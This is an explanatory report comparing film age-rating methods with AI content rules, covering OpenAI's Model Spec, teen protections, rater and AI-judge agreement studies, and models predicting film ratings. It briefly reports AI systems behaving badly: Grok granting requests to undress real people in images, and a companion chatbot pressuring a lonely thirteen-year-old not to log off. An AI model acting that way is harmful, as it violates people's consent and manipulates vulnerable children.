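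| A colleague's photograph, altered to show her in a bikini | PG | She never agreed to it |
| A companion telling a lonely thirteen-year-old that it will be hurt if she logs off | PG | Pressure on a child who may believe it |

A film rating works for the first two rows if the company knows the user's age. It fails for the other two because the more serious problem gets the milder rating. Lowering the permitted rating from R to PG would block the novelist's battle but still allow the altered photograph and the companion's plea.

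Age-rating boards also never needed a rule about time, because a film ends and the viewer has to choose another one. A companion chatbot can continue the same relationship for years and remember what the user told it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California signed a judgment, agreed between Meta and American state attorneys general, that requires the company to cut teenagers off from Instagram and Facebook after two hours a day and lock them out overnight, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The judgment covers social media, but Colorado's attorney general said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to Whitford and Miller's *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (2026).

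### The case for borrowing anyway

Parents already know film ratings. Nearly all the parents in the Motion Picture Association's survey found its ratings helpful, and no AI company could expect the same for a scale it invented. Few parents will read a long content policy, but most have some idea of what a PG-13 film is like. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, made a similar argument for the country's online safety codes. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says they bring online the protections "we all grew up with".

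Borrowing a film rating also gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Critics can check a promise of PG-13 answers against published criteria and thousands of rated films, whereas a company that promises only "age-appropriate" answers can defend almost any answer. The film criteria are a sensible place to start for fiction and invented images, where the worry is blood, nudity or swearing.

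But people can be familiar with a label without understanding it. Fewer than half of the parents in the same survey accepted the F-word at PG-13, although CARA allows it. In a survey by the research firm Ipsos, Meta reports, 90% of American parents of teenagers thought its new settings would make it easier to understand what their child was likely to see. This measures how well informed parents expect to feel. A better test would show parents ten requests from teenagers, ask what a "13+" chatbot would do with each, and compare their guesses with its actual answers. Parents might guess well on swearing and gore, but they would have little basis for predicting its response to a question about dieting or a declaration of love, and a familiar label could make them overconfident.

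A company could keep most of the benefit by using film language only for content that films and AI output share. It could describe its fiction as having "violence and language similar to a PG-13 film", and state separately whether the chatbot plays romantic partners, remembers conversations or edits photographs of real people.

### Do app-store ratings do better?

App stores already give chatbots age ratings, as they do other apps, usually based on a questionnaire that the developer fills in, such as IARC's. An app rating is at least designed for this kind of product. A chatbot is a service with features, and a questionnaire can cover features that a film doesn't have, as the American games board's does for its "Interactive Elements".

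Content is much harder to describe with an app rating than with a film rating, because one label has to cover everything the model might write or draw. A store that rated each chatbot by its worst possible output might have to give nearly all of them an 18, and parents would learn nothing from the label. Rating by typical output would miss rare but serious content. In the AI Forensics sample, the 30 images of young women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes made up 0.15% of the total. A reviewer who checked 100 images at random would have had about an 86% chance of seeing none of them.

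An app's behaviour can also change while its rating stays the same. When Grok began granting requests to undress people in images, a label based on an earlier questionnaire would have immediately become outdated. A film stays the same, so its rating becomes outdated only when society changes.

Unlike most boards, stores can remove a product from sale in a single step. In January 2026, women's and children's advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to drop Grok, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026). But removal is too severe a penalty for ordinary mistakes, and it doesn't stop people from using a chatbot through a website.

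App ratings would probably work best if certain features triggered a minimum age, as simulated gambling now does for games in Australia. The Classification Board has suggested a minimum age for online chat too. The same approach would suit chatbots that play a romantic partner, since a store could check for that feature without reading any conversations. The rating would still not determine what the chatbot may write to users old enough to use it.

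## How are AI content rules written, and what would a board do differently?

Film ratings cover only part of what an AI model can produce, so developers also write their own rules. One of the most detailed public examples is the Model Spec, which describes how models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, should behave. It covers much of the same content as a board's guidelines and includes worked examples, but it has no severity scale.

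### OpenAI's rules for adults

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The October 2025 version has five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a "root" rule, while a hint from the user can override a "guideline".

| Material | Rule in October 2025 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content about protected groups, including slurs | None, except in critical, analytical or educational contexts | Nobody |
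| Erotica and extreme gore | None, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts | OpenAI |
| Gratuitous insults and abuse | None, unless someone explicitly asks | Users and developers |
| Swearing | Avoid by default | Anyone, even by implication |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. A short, balding professor who asks for a "roast" of himself should get one. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also uses a roast to explain OpenAI's defaults.

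The five levels rank rules by how fixed they are, whereas a board's categories rank material by how strong it is. The Spec has no steps between a bloodless punch and "extreme gore", which the rule doesn't define. An adult could therefore get the restaurant stabbing with any amount of blood short of "extreme".

The exception for artistic contexts is also unclear. A short story seems artistic, but when a user in one worked example asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the approved answer leaves out the explicit detail. This makes the exception much narrower than its wording suggests, with no explanation of what would qualify. The rule's only other example is a question about sex education, so developers and users have no worked example about gore.

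The exception to the rule on hateful content doesn't mention fiction. A novelist who needs convincing dialogue for a racist sheriff would have to argue that the scene is "critical". The BBFC addresses a similar question more directly by considering whether the film disapproves of the language.

Most worked examples in the Spec pair a request with one answer marked compliant and another marked as a violation. The most useful examples are two requests for a roommate ad. The model should leave out "no white people" but may include "no parents". The requests are otherwise identical, so a reader can see that the rule depends on whether the excluded group is protected.

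OpenAI is more lenient about text that users supply. A novelist can paste in a gory chapter and have the model translate it or correct the grammar, as long as the model adds no new gore. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version excluded only sexual content involving minors from this exception. OpenAI argues that translating text a user already has does little to increase the harm they can do. A board would have no reason to treat the novelist's gore differently from gore the model wrote, since readers see the same content either way.

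OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, but most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). A proposed "adult mode" would allow erotica for adults, but it still had no launch date in September (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

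### One set of rules for ages 13 to 17

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to take part in "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with teenagers.

The model may not play a teenager's romantic or sexual partner in the first person, even if the teenager presents the request as fiction, history or education, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. This works as a threshold rule, because context makes no difference. A strict rule seems reasonable here because a fourteen-year-old could become attached to the chatbot whatever the setting of the scene.

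In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026: *ChatGPT for Teens*). If OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the under-18 version. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, soon reported that some of the promised protections did not work (Harrison Dupré, 2026: *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

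A board would probably object to OpenAI's single category for ages 13 to 17. The BBFC has separate standards for 12 and 15. With one category, OpenAI has to be too strict with the oldest teenagers, be too lenient with the youngest, or rely on the model to adjust for age. Its age-prediction software may not be able to tell a fourteen-year-old from a sixteen-year-old, but parents who link their account to their child's could supply the age.

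### Rules built on judgement and rules built on hazards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement. Its constitution of January 2026 describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and gives reasons more often than fixed rules. A business can have Claude depict violence in fiction, but Claude should still hold back if the user appears to be a minor or the request would promote real violence. The constitution doesn't grade violence, and it has no equivalent of OpenAI's long series of paired answers. Anthropic consulted outside experts on it. Their advice is useful for questions of harm but is poor evidence of what parents or readers will accept.

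AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, defines twelve categories of hazards, including violent crimes, sex-related crimes, hate and sexual content. Companies and academic researchers developed the categories in a working group. An evaluator decides only whether each answer violates a definition. AILuminate then grades the whole system on a five-step scale, from poor to excellent, based on how often its answers violate the definitions.

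AILuminate's violent crimes category covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes. A bloody battle in a novel does none of these things, and the benchmark has no separate category for gore or swearing. A model could therefore get an excellent grade and still describe a disembowelling in a bedtime story for a six-year-old. A parent could easily misread the grade as a sign that the model is suitable for children, though this isn't a fault in a benchmark about hazards.

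Novelcrafter, a company that sells writing software, does grade severity. Its *NSFW Model Testing Details* reports tests of how models handle violence, bullying and other subjects at low, medium and high levels. "Low" graphic violence, for instance, means small amounts of blood or gore that the text doesn't describe graphically. The page is a buyer's guide with no official standing, but it gives novelists an idea of how far each model will go, which the developers' own rules don't.

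### Policies that a classifier can read

Developers have usually built content filters by training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. If a developer later decides that brief depictions of injury are acceptable for teenagers, it has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy as input along with the text to be classified, and output a decision with their reasoning, so a developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

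OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for these models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content and romantic or violent roleplay, among other subjects, and draw on research into how teenagers differ from adults. OpenAI warns that without clear policies, developers get gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or "overly broad filtering", an argument boards would recognise.

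A developer could give such a classifier a rule with four levels, instead of only permitting or forbidding content, and use the same decision differently in a children's app and a screenwriting tool. But easy editing also has a drawback. A board has to consult on, publish and announce a new standard, while a developer could change a policy in an afternoon without telling anyone. Unless the company keeps a dated copy of every version, nobody could later work out whether decisions changed because of the rule or the model.

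### Who gets a say in the rules?

OpenAI has asked members of the public about its rules at least twice. For the February 2025 version of the Spec, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, according to *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*. Later that year, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people in various countries judge model answers, and compared their preferences with the Spec, in an exercise it called "collective alignment".

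The exercise contributed to the September 2025 revision. OpenAI lists a clarification about confidential instructions alongside "several other improvements based on public input". None of the changes it describes in that entry concerns violence, sex or swearing. After OpenAI published the first Spec in 2024, many users and developers did comment on these subjects, saying they wanted a "grown-up mode". But people who write in to a company are self-selected, like the young film enthusiasts who answered the survey on the BBFC's website.

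A random sample of 1,000 people can measure an overall percentage to within about three points. If the sample is divided evenly among twenty countries, each country has 50 people and a margin of error of about fourteen points. That is too wide to show whether Swedes would accept more sex in a story than Americans, which is the kind of difference national film ratings suggest.

A board would also ask about borderline material, as the BBFC does. An AI company could show parents three versions of the restaurant stabbing, with one, three and ten sentences about the wound, and ask what age each would suit. Their answers would help the company set a limit for teenagers, whereas knowing that parents generally approve of "minimising harm" would not.

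### Reaction or rule?

A company needs people to label examples, both to train a filter and to test one. It can ask each labeller, "Do you find this too violent?" or "Does this break the written rule?" *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) calls the first approach *descriptive*, because it records the range of opinion, and the second *prescriptive*, because it is meant to produce one consistent answer.

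If four in ten labellers in a descriptive survey find the stabbing too violent for a teenager, the split is evidence about public opinion. But when four in ten trained raters think it breaks a rule and the other six think it doesn't, either the rule is unclear or some of the raters have misapplied it. A company that mixes the two kinds of label can't tell whether a disagreement reflects differing opinions or a problem with the rule or how it was applied.

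Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement among people labelling posts that might contain hate speech. Labellers with detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than labellers who gave their own opinion. A third group received only a short definition and agreed about as little as the group giving their own opinion. A one-line policy such as "no extreme gore" may therefore do little to make raters consistent.

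Later work found a problem with a third approach, in which labellers record facts and the company uses them to decide whether a rule was broken. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan and colleagues had some people judge whether items, such as pictures of dogs, broke a stated rule. Others recorded only the relevant facts, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. Applying the rule to these recorded facts produced more violations than asking people directly whether the items broke it. People seem to make allowances that the written rule doesn't contain when they know their answer will condemn something.

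Kijkwijzer's software calculates a rating from coders' factual answers. These ratings may be consistent but stricter than the ones the same coders would choose themselves. A developer who copies this system could check for this by having a second group rate a sample of the same scenes directly.

Age-rating boards use surveys to help set a standard, which trained raters then apply. AI companies often don't separate these stages. When a developer trains a model on which of two answers people prefer, the labellers' reactions shape its behaviour directly, and nobody writes down the standard they applied.

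### A violence rule written by a board's method

An invented rule for a story-writing model shows how the parts could fit together. Its age limits are placeholders that a company would need to test with parents and teenagers.

The rule first defines violence as a character's use of force to hurt another, and the injuries that result. Accidents and illness belong under other elements, and a separate policy covers instructions for hurting people in real life. The rule then sets four levels of impact, described in terms of prose because close-ups and slow motion don't apply to text.

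| Level | What the scene contains | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mild | Force, but no description of injury | Everyone |
| 2. Moderate | Blood or a wound, described briefly | Ages 13 and over |
| 3. Strong | Wounds or pain in detail for part of the scene | Adults |
| 4. Extreme | A long passage mainly about mutilation or suffering | Adults who have switched it on |

Five context factors can move a scene up or down by at most one level. Realism, a helpless victim and relish in the cruelty count towards a higher level. Comedy or fantasy counts towards a lower one, and so does attention to grief and other consequences.

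There is one threshold rule. If the user has said that the victim is a real, living person, the model doesn't write the scene.

Three decided cases show where the borders lie:

- The restaurant stabbing, with two sentences on the wound, is level 2. The injury is brief. Realism counts against the scene, but the attention to the aftermath offsets it.
- The same scene is level 3 after the user has asked three times for more about the wound, which now fills a long paragraph. The rater judges the whole scene as it stands, not the latest addition.
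- Two skeleton knights hack off each other's arms and carry on bickering. This is level 1. Severed arms would normally count as an injury, but nobody bleeds or feels pain, and the comedy lowers the level.

Every decision must come with a short reason that names the level, the factors that moved it and the closest decided case.

Suppose an adult on default settings asks for a scene from the First World War. A shell has torn open a soldier's abdomen, and he takes an hour to die while a friend holds his hand. Nearly the whole passage is about suffering, so it starts at level 4. The realism and the soldier's helplessness are reasons to leave it there, while the friend's grief is a reason to lower it to 3. No decided case marks the border between 3 and 4, and two careful raters could disagree.

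At a board, this scene would go to a senior rater. Suppose she chooses level 3 and gives the reason "The passage is about the friend's grief, and the wound takes up four sentences." The adult gets the scene, and the rater's decision becomes the fourth published case. If a sixteen-year-old asks for the same scene for a history project, the limit is level 2, so the model writes the death with only a brief mention of the wound. Under a yes-or-no rule, the model would have to either refuse the teenager or provide the full version.

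In the second request, a woman planning a murder-mystery party wants a comic story in which her friend Priya turns up dead in the conservatory, with no description of injury. The story is plainly level 1, but the threshold rule blocks this harmless party game because Priya is real and alive, and the user has said so. Film ratings have the same problem when a grieving widower's second expletive makes a film an R.

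The developer could let the model ignore the threshold whenever the story seems friendly, but then the rule would no longer be a threshold. Applying it only from level 2 upwards would be simpler. The model could then write about the party but would still refuse to describe a named colleague bleeding on the office carpet. A separate rule on harassment would have to cover bloodless stories in which the colleague is slapped and humiliated.

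### Would such a rule hold up?

Priya's party supports the objection that long rules are brittle, since one extra sentence produced an absurd result. The rule is also less complete than it looks. Five factors that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, or 128 across four levels, and three decided cases cover very few of them. OpenAI seems to have moved towards broader principles partly for this reason. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address".

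But OpenAI's earlier argument for specific rules still has merit. It wrote in 2025 that working everything out from general principles would make behaviour "less predictable for people". A novelist would struggle to predict how a model that only has to "minimise harm" will treat her battle scene. The one-level cap is a compromise that leaves room for judgement but stops a clever argument about context from turning level 4 into level 1. A developer could also track how often the written reasons cite no similar case. If that happens in half of all decisions, the rule needs more cases or fewer factors.

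Worked cases can also mislead when several considerations all point the same way. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have such "overdetermined answers". Suppose that in a published case, the model refuses a child's request for a gory, realistic scene about a real person. Everyone would agree with the refusal, but nobody could tell which of the four facts was enough to justify it. The two versions of the restaurant stabbing avoid this problem because only the length of the description changes. Even so, a model might learn the wrong lesson from them, such as that restaurants are safe and long paragraphs are not. Setting the same pair in a castle and on a spaceship would help show whether it had.

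The requirement to give reasons is also weaker for software than for people. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, and that reason may have little to do with how it reached the decision. Reasons are still useful because a reviewer can check them against the scene, for example by counting the sentences when the model says a wound takes up four.

Publishing the rule encourages users to write right up to its limit, just as film studios seem to have learned how much bloodless gunfire a PG-13 rating allows. This does no harm for most fiction, because if level 3 is acceptable for adults, a novelist who aims for the top of level 3 has done nothing wrong. It becomes a problem when the rule measures the wrong thing, for example if it counts wounds in a story whose cruelty is mainly psychological.

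The threshold about real people is much easier to evade. Anyone who has read it can leave out that the victim is a colleague, and the model will usually have no way of knowing. Keeping the rule secret would help only until the first refusal revealed it. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the model follows its rules. *SpecEval* (2025) did this by generating test prompts for each statement in developers' published specifications. A developer could reasonably publish the standard and its decided cases but keep secret how its filters detect evasion. OpenAI has gone further in one respect, by releasing some of its test prompts as well as the Spec.

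## How consistently are content rules applied to AI output?

An AI company can't have a group discuss every chatbot reply, so it relies on labellers working alone, or on other AI models, to decide whether an output breaks a rule. Researchers have tested how often labellers and models agree, and the results depend heavily on the question the researchers ask.

### What 104 people made of 350 conversations

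For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 chatbot conversations. Most labelling projects use only three to five people per item. The researchers dropped 19 labellers for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. The labellers answered 16 questions about the last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made the verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the 36,400 verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

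A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert considered the reply unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. The difference is mostly systematic, so adding more labellers would not remove it. The experts belong to the team that writes the labelling guidelines, so they may notice breaches that ordinary users overlook or don't mind.

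Majority voting probably creates part of the gap. If 45 of the 104 labellers consider a reply unsafe, the majority label is still "safe". A company that stores only that label will treat the reply like one that nobody objected to.

Some of the conversations give labellers very little information on which to base a judgement. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, reproduces an example from a second DICES collection, in which 173 people in the United States and India labelled parts of 990 conversations. After the user says they are fine, the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One labeller might find this reply cold or manipulative, while another might see nothing wrong with it.

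Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within ethnic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino labellers scored highest on a measure of reliability, while White labellers were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. The two measures can differ for the same reason that exact agreement and kappa can. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so both results are weak evidence about these groups in general.

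### What an average hides

A newer dataset, DIVE, has enough raters to compare groups more carefully. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters saw 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. About 20 to 30 or more people rated each image on a five-point scale for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

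Overall agreement was 0.24 on a scale like kappa's, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers had chosen images that divided an earlier set of raters, starting with those that had split them evenly, so a company can infer little from this figure about agreement on ordinary images.

The differences between groups were small on average. The table shows how likely a person from one group was to give a higher harm score than a person from another, where 50% means no difference.

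| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Woman higher than man | 55% | 52% |
| Black rater higher than White rater | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Age had little effect on agreement between raters by itself, but it mattered in combination with ethnicity. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for Generation Z as a whole was 1.04. A company that balanced its raters by age alone would therefore miss most of this pattern.

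Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that companies normally use by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels usually passed. White panels usually passed 17 images that the others flagged.

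An average doesn't show whether objections to an image come mainly from one group or from people across all groups. Suppose 100 people label a picture that mocks a religious minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. If 16 of the 20 call it harmful, along with 8 of the other 80, then 24% of the labelers object, and the picture passes. A second picture might also get 24%, with objections spread evenly across groups. The company needs the results for each group to see that most objections to the first picture come from the minority it mocks.

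Even with those results, the company has to decide whose view should count. A picture of people drinking alcohol could produce the same split, with one group finding it offensive and another finding it ordinary. If the rule concerns harm to the group in the picture, its members' views may deserve extra weight, but the case for that is weaker if the rule concerns taste.

Trained raters and automatic filters don't solve the problem. Five people trained in safety policy had already labelled the images, and their majority vote flagged 24% of them. Two automatic filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged 34% and 25%. Yet all three sources flagged the same image in only 88 cases out of 1,000. Their agreement also varied by type of content:

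| Type of image | Flagged by at least one source | Flagged by all three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 185 | 51 | 28% |
| Violent | 163 | 21 | 13% |
| Biased | 143 | 16 | 11% |

Agreement was highest for explicit images, perhaps because nudity is fairly easy to see. Recognising a stereotype often takes cultural knowledge, and all three sources passed many of the biased images that the 637 raters considered harmful. Agreement was almost as low for violent images, even though blood and weapons are visible too. Perhaps the sources detected the same violence but applied different limits on how much was acceptable, as film boards often do.

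Training evidently doesn't make people stricter about everything. The experts in DICES were stricter than the public, but the trained raters in DIVE missed much of the bias that the public noticed. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

### Narrower questions

DICES and DIVE mainly collect people's own judgements, so their low agreement partly reflects real differences of opinion. People agree much more when they apply a precise rule. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models respect research integrity, three people used the same written instructions to classify 997 model responses. Each pair agreed on 91% to 93% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.89.

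*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, also kept the question narrow, asking people only whether each response was an example of one named violation. Their answers matched an AI judge's 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The check was small, with six people and 90 responses.

These projects differ from DICES in subject as well as method, so they don't prove that better instructions caused the higher agreement. But they fit Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines increase agreement. *SciIntBench* also shows a limit, since its three people agreed least on "covert" prompts, which presumably disguise an improper request as an ordinary one.

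### Three AI judges and one set of rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is much harder for AI judges to apply, because it contains many principles that can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that expose such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had AI models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

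Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed. They then gave three AI judges the whole Model Spec, a request and an answer from one of five OpenAI models. Each judge labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Kappa for the three judges together was 0.42. Combining these rates with the published agreement between each pair shows which judge flagged the disputed answers:

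| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Only the first flagged it | Only the second flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no judge was consistently strict or lenient. That is true of individual cases, but Claude was clearly stricter overall, which accounts for some of its disagreement with the other two. The last row is better evidence that the judges interpreted the rules differently. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same share of answers but disagreed on 23% of them, which a difference in strictness can't explain.

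The researchers read the judges' reasons and attributed most disagreements to interpretation, not oversight. Three of their examples show what this means:

- A parent wanted a science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change. The model provided one, and o3 accepted it because everything in it was correct. Claude flagged it because leaving out established science made it unreliable.
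- A user asked how a bank decides whom to lend to, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the answer as educational. The lack of a disclaimer about financial advice led o3 to flag it.
- A user wanted their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal as polite pushback, while Claude cited the exception that lets users transform their own text.

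Each disagreement points to a question the rules leave open: whether "factual" forbids omissions as well as false statements, when an educational example needs a disclaimer, and how far a model can push back against a harmless request to rewrite something. OpenAI could answer each with a clearer definition or a worked example.

The same method would work on the invented violence rule for a story-writing model, under which stories for teenagers may include a wound if it is "described briefly". Suppose one judge counts four short sentences as brief, while another objects because they take up half the scene. The developer could define "briefly" as no more than three sentences and give both judges a fresh set of scenes. If they agree more often, the wording was probably the problem. If they don't, they may be making mistakes or may disagree about something else, such as how realistic the wound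 is.

Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to be difficult, so their figures probably understate agreement on everyday requests. The three judges are also 2025 models, and much stronger ones are now available. No panel of people judged the same 5,000 answers, so nobody knows whether people would have agreed more often than the models did.

How a company combines the judges' verdicts can matter more than which judges it uses. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models gave a problematic answer to the same request, among the requests on which those models differed most. The share was 9.7% by majority vote of the judges and 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. A company could report either figure from the same verdicts, so the figure means little unless the company also explains how it combined them.

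### Grades are harder than yes or no

AI judges can agree closely on a simple decision. In *SciIntBench*, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 96% of more than 20,000 responses, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement fell to 92% on covert prompts, the type that people found hardest.

AI judges agree much less often when they grade severity. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two AI judges assessed the same 140 responses to requests on subjects such as corruption and surveillance. They agreed in 95% of cases on whether the model had complied, but gave the same harm grade in only 63%. Their grades were within one step of each other in 98% of cases. Netflix's rating tool had a similar pattern of errors.

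In the invented violence rule, level 2 is open to teenagers and level 3 only to adults. If one judge rates a wound 2 and another rates it 3, they disagree about whether a fourteen-year-old may read the scene. A company could have a person review scenes near that limit and let software rate the rest, since a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 matters only for children under 13.

Adding AI judges doesn't necessarily make ratings more consistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity. So running the same judge twice would have made the results look more reliable than they were. Raw agreement between judges was also misleading, because they labelled most answers "safe".

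AI judges can agree because they share a mistake, so a company that checks one model only against another could wrongly conclude that both are doing well. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared the verdicts of twelve models with those of experts. When judging the coherence of replies to hate speech, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.76, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was only 0.21. Some of that gap could come from disagreement among the experts, but the models clearly shared a standard that the experts did not.

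### Predicting film ratings from dialogue

Film ratings are a useful test for AI models because a board has already given each film an official rating. In *Rating for Parents*, Shafaei, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues (2019) were the first to predict American film ratings automatically from dialogue. They collected about 7,000 films and trained a neural network on the words, the emotions those words suggested and each film's genre.

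The network predicted the right rating for 547 of 702 test films, or 78%. Always predicting R would have been right for 57%. Most of its errors were off by one category, such as predicting PG-13 for an R film. It misclassified all nine G films and both NC-17 films, probably because it was trained on so few examples of either.

Shafaei and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that used only the percentage of bad words. It scored 64% on F1, against 78% for the full network. F1 combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Swearing is evidently a good clue to an American rating but far from sufficient to predict it.

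By 2026, general-purpose language models could attempt to rate films for several countries without special training. In CineSubBench, Nayeem and colleagues gave nine models a film's subtitles without its title and asked for its rating in ten national systems. The collection contains 1,012 films, but nearly all the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 200. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched the official rating 78% of the time, while the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, matched it 34% of the time.

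The results varied widely by country. The table's second column shows how often a model would be right if it always guessed the country's most common rating.

| Country | Most common rating | Average of nine models | Best model | Errors that were too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 72% | 91% | 39% |
| Britain | 47% | 65% | 89% | 57% |
| Australia | 43% | 65% | 89% | 65% |
| Germany | 46% | 54% | 81% | 86% |
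| Sweden | 40% | 59% | 71% | 64% |
| Brazil | 31% | 47% | 69% | 21% |
| France | 72% | 32% | 74% | 95% |

For France, eight of the nine models did worse than a program that rated every film suitable for all audiences. The ninth, Gemini, scored 74%, but with about 200 films that is too close to the program's 72% to count as an improvement. The models seem to have rated films as if France restricted the same sort of material as other countries.

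The instruction to "be conservative" when a judgement would require pictures may have contributed to the overly strict French ratings. It can't fully explain them, because models given the same instruction mostly rated too leniently for Brazil. Making every rating one step milder would therefore improve the French results but worsen the Brazilian ones.

Models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. Nayeem and colleagues asked the models to predict the minimum age recommended by Common Sense Media. Gemini's predictions were within one year for 81% of films and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 79%. But Sol's predictions were too high for 48% of films and too low for 21%, while Gemini's were too high for 15% and too low for 51%.

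Even the language of the subtitles can change a predicted rating. Sol predicted NC-17 for the United States and 18 for Britain from the English subtitles of *The Master* (2012). It predicted R and 15, both correct, from the Vietnamese subtitles. The translation may have softened the swearing. Nayeem and colleagues chose this film as an illustration, but on average Sol was slightly more accurate with English subtitles.

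### Strong words and mild ones

CineSubBench also tested whether models could find each line of bad language and put it in the right category. For strong profanity, mainly the F-word and its variants, Sol's F1 was 99.6% and Gemini's 99.1%. For mild obscenity, the scores fell to 40% and 52%.

Sol's errors on mild obscenity were mostly false alarms. It found 72% of the mildly obscene lines, but its F1 score implies that only about 27% of the lines it flagged belonged in that category. Some of the others contained bad language from a different category. The labels used to score the model are also debatable, because Nayeem and colleagues produced them with word lists and rules, then checked the disputed cases by hand. A model that flagged a euphemism missing from the lists would be marked wrong even if many parents agreed with it.

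The best models could therefore apply a threshold rule such as CARA's limit on the F-word very reliably. They would be much less reliable with a rule against "frequent mild language", which requires deciding what counts as mild language before counting it.

People and models have trouble with similar material. The sources in DIVE agreed more on sexually explicit images than on bias, and AI judges disagreed most about cultural sensitivity. But the causes can differ. When labellers from two groups disagree about a stereotype, both may be reporting their reactions accurately, and training shouldn't remove the difference. A model that gives a 16 to a film France passed for everyone has misjudged the French standard, and a developer could correct that error with French examples.

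### How far the film results go

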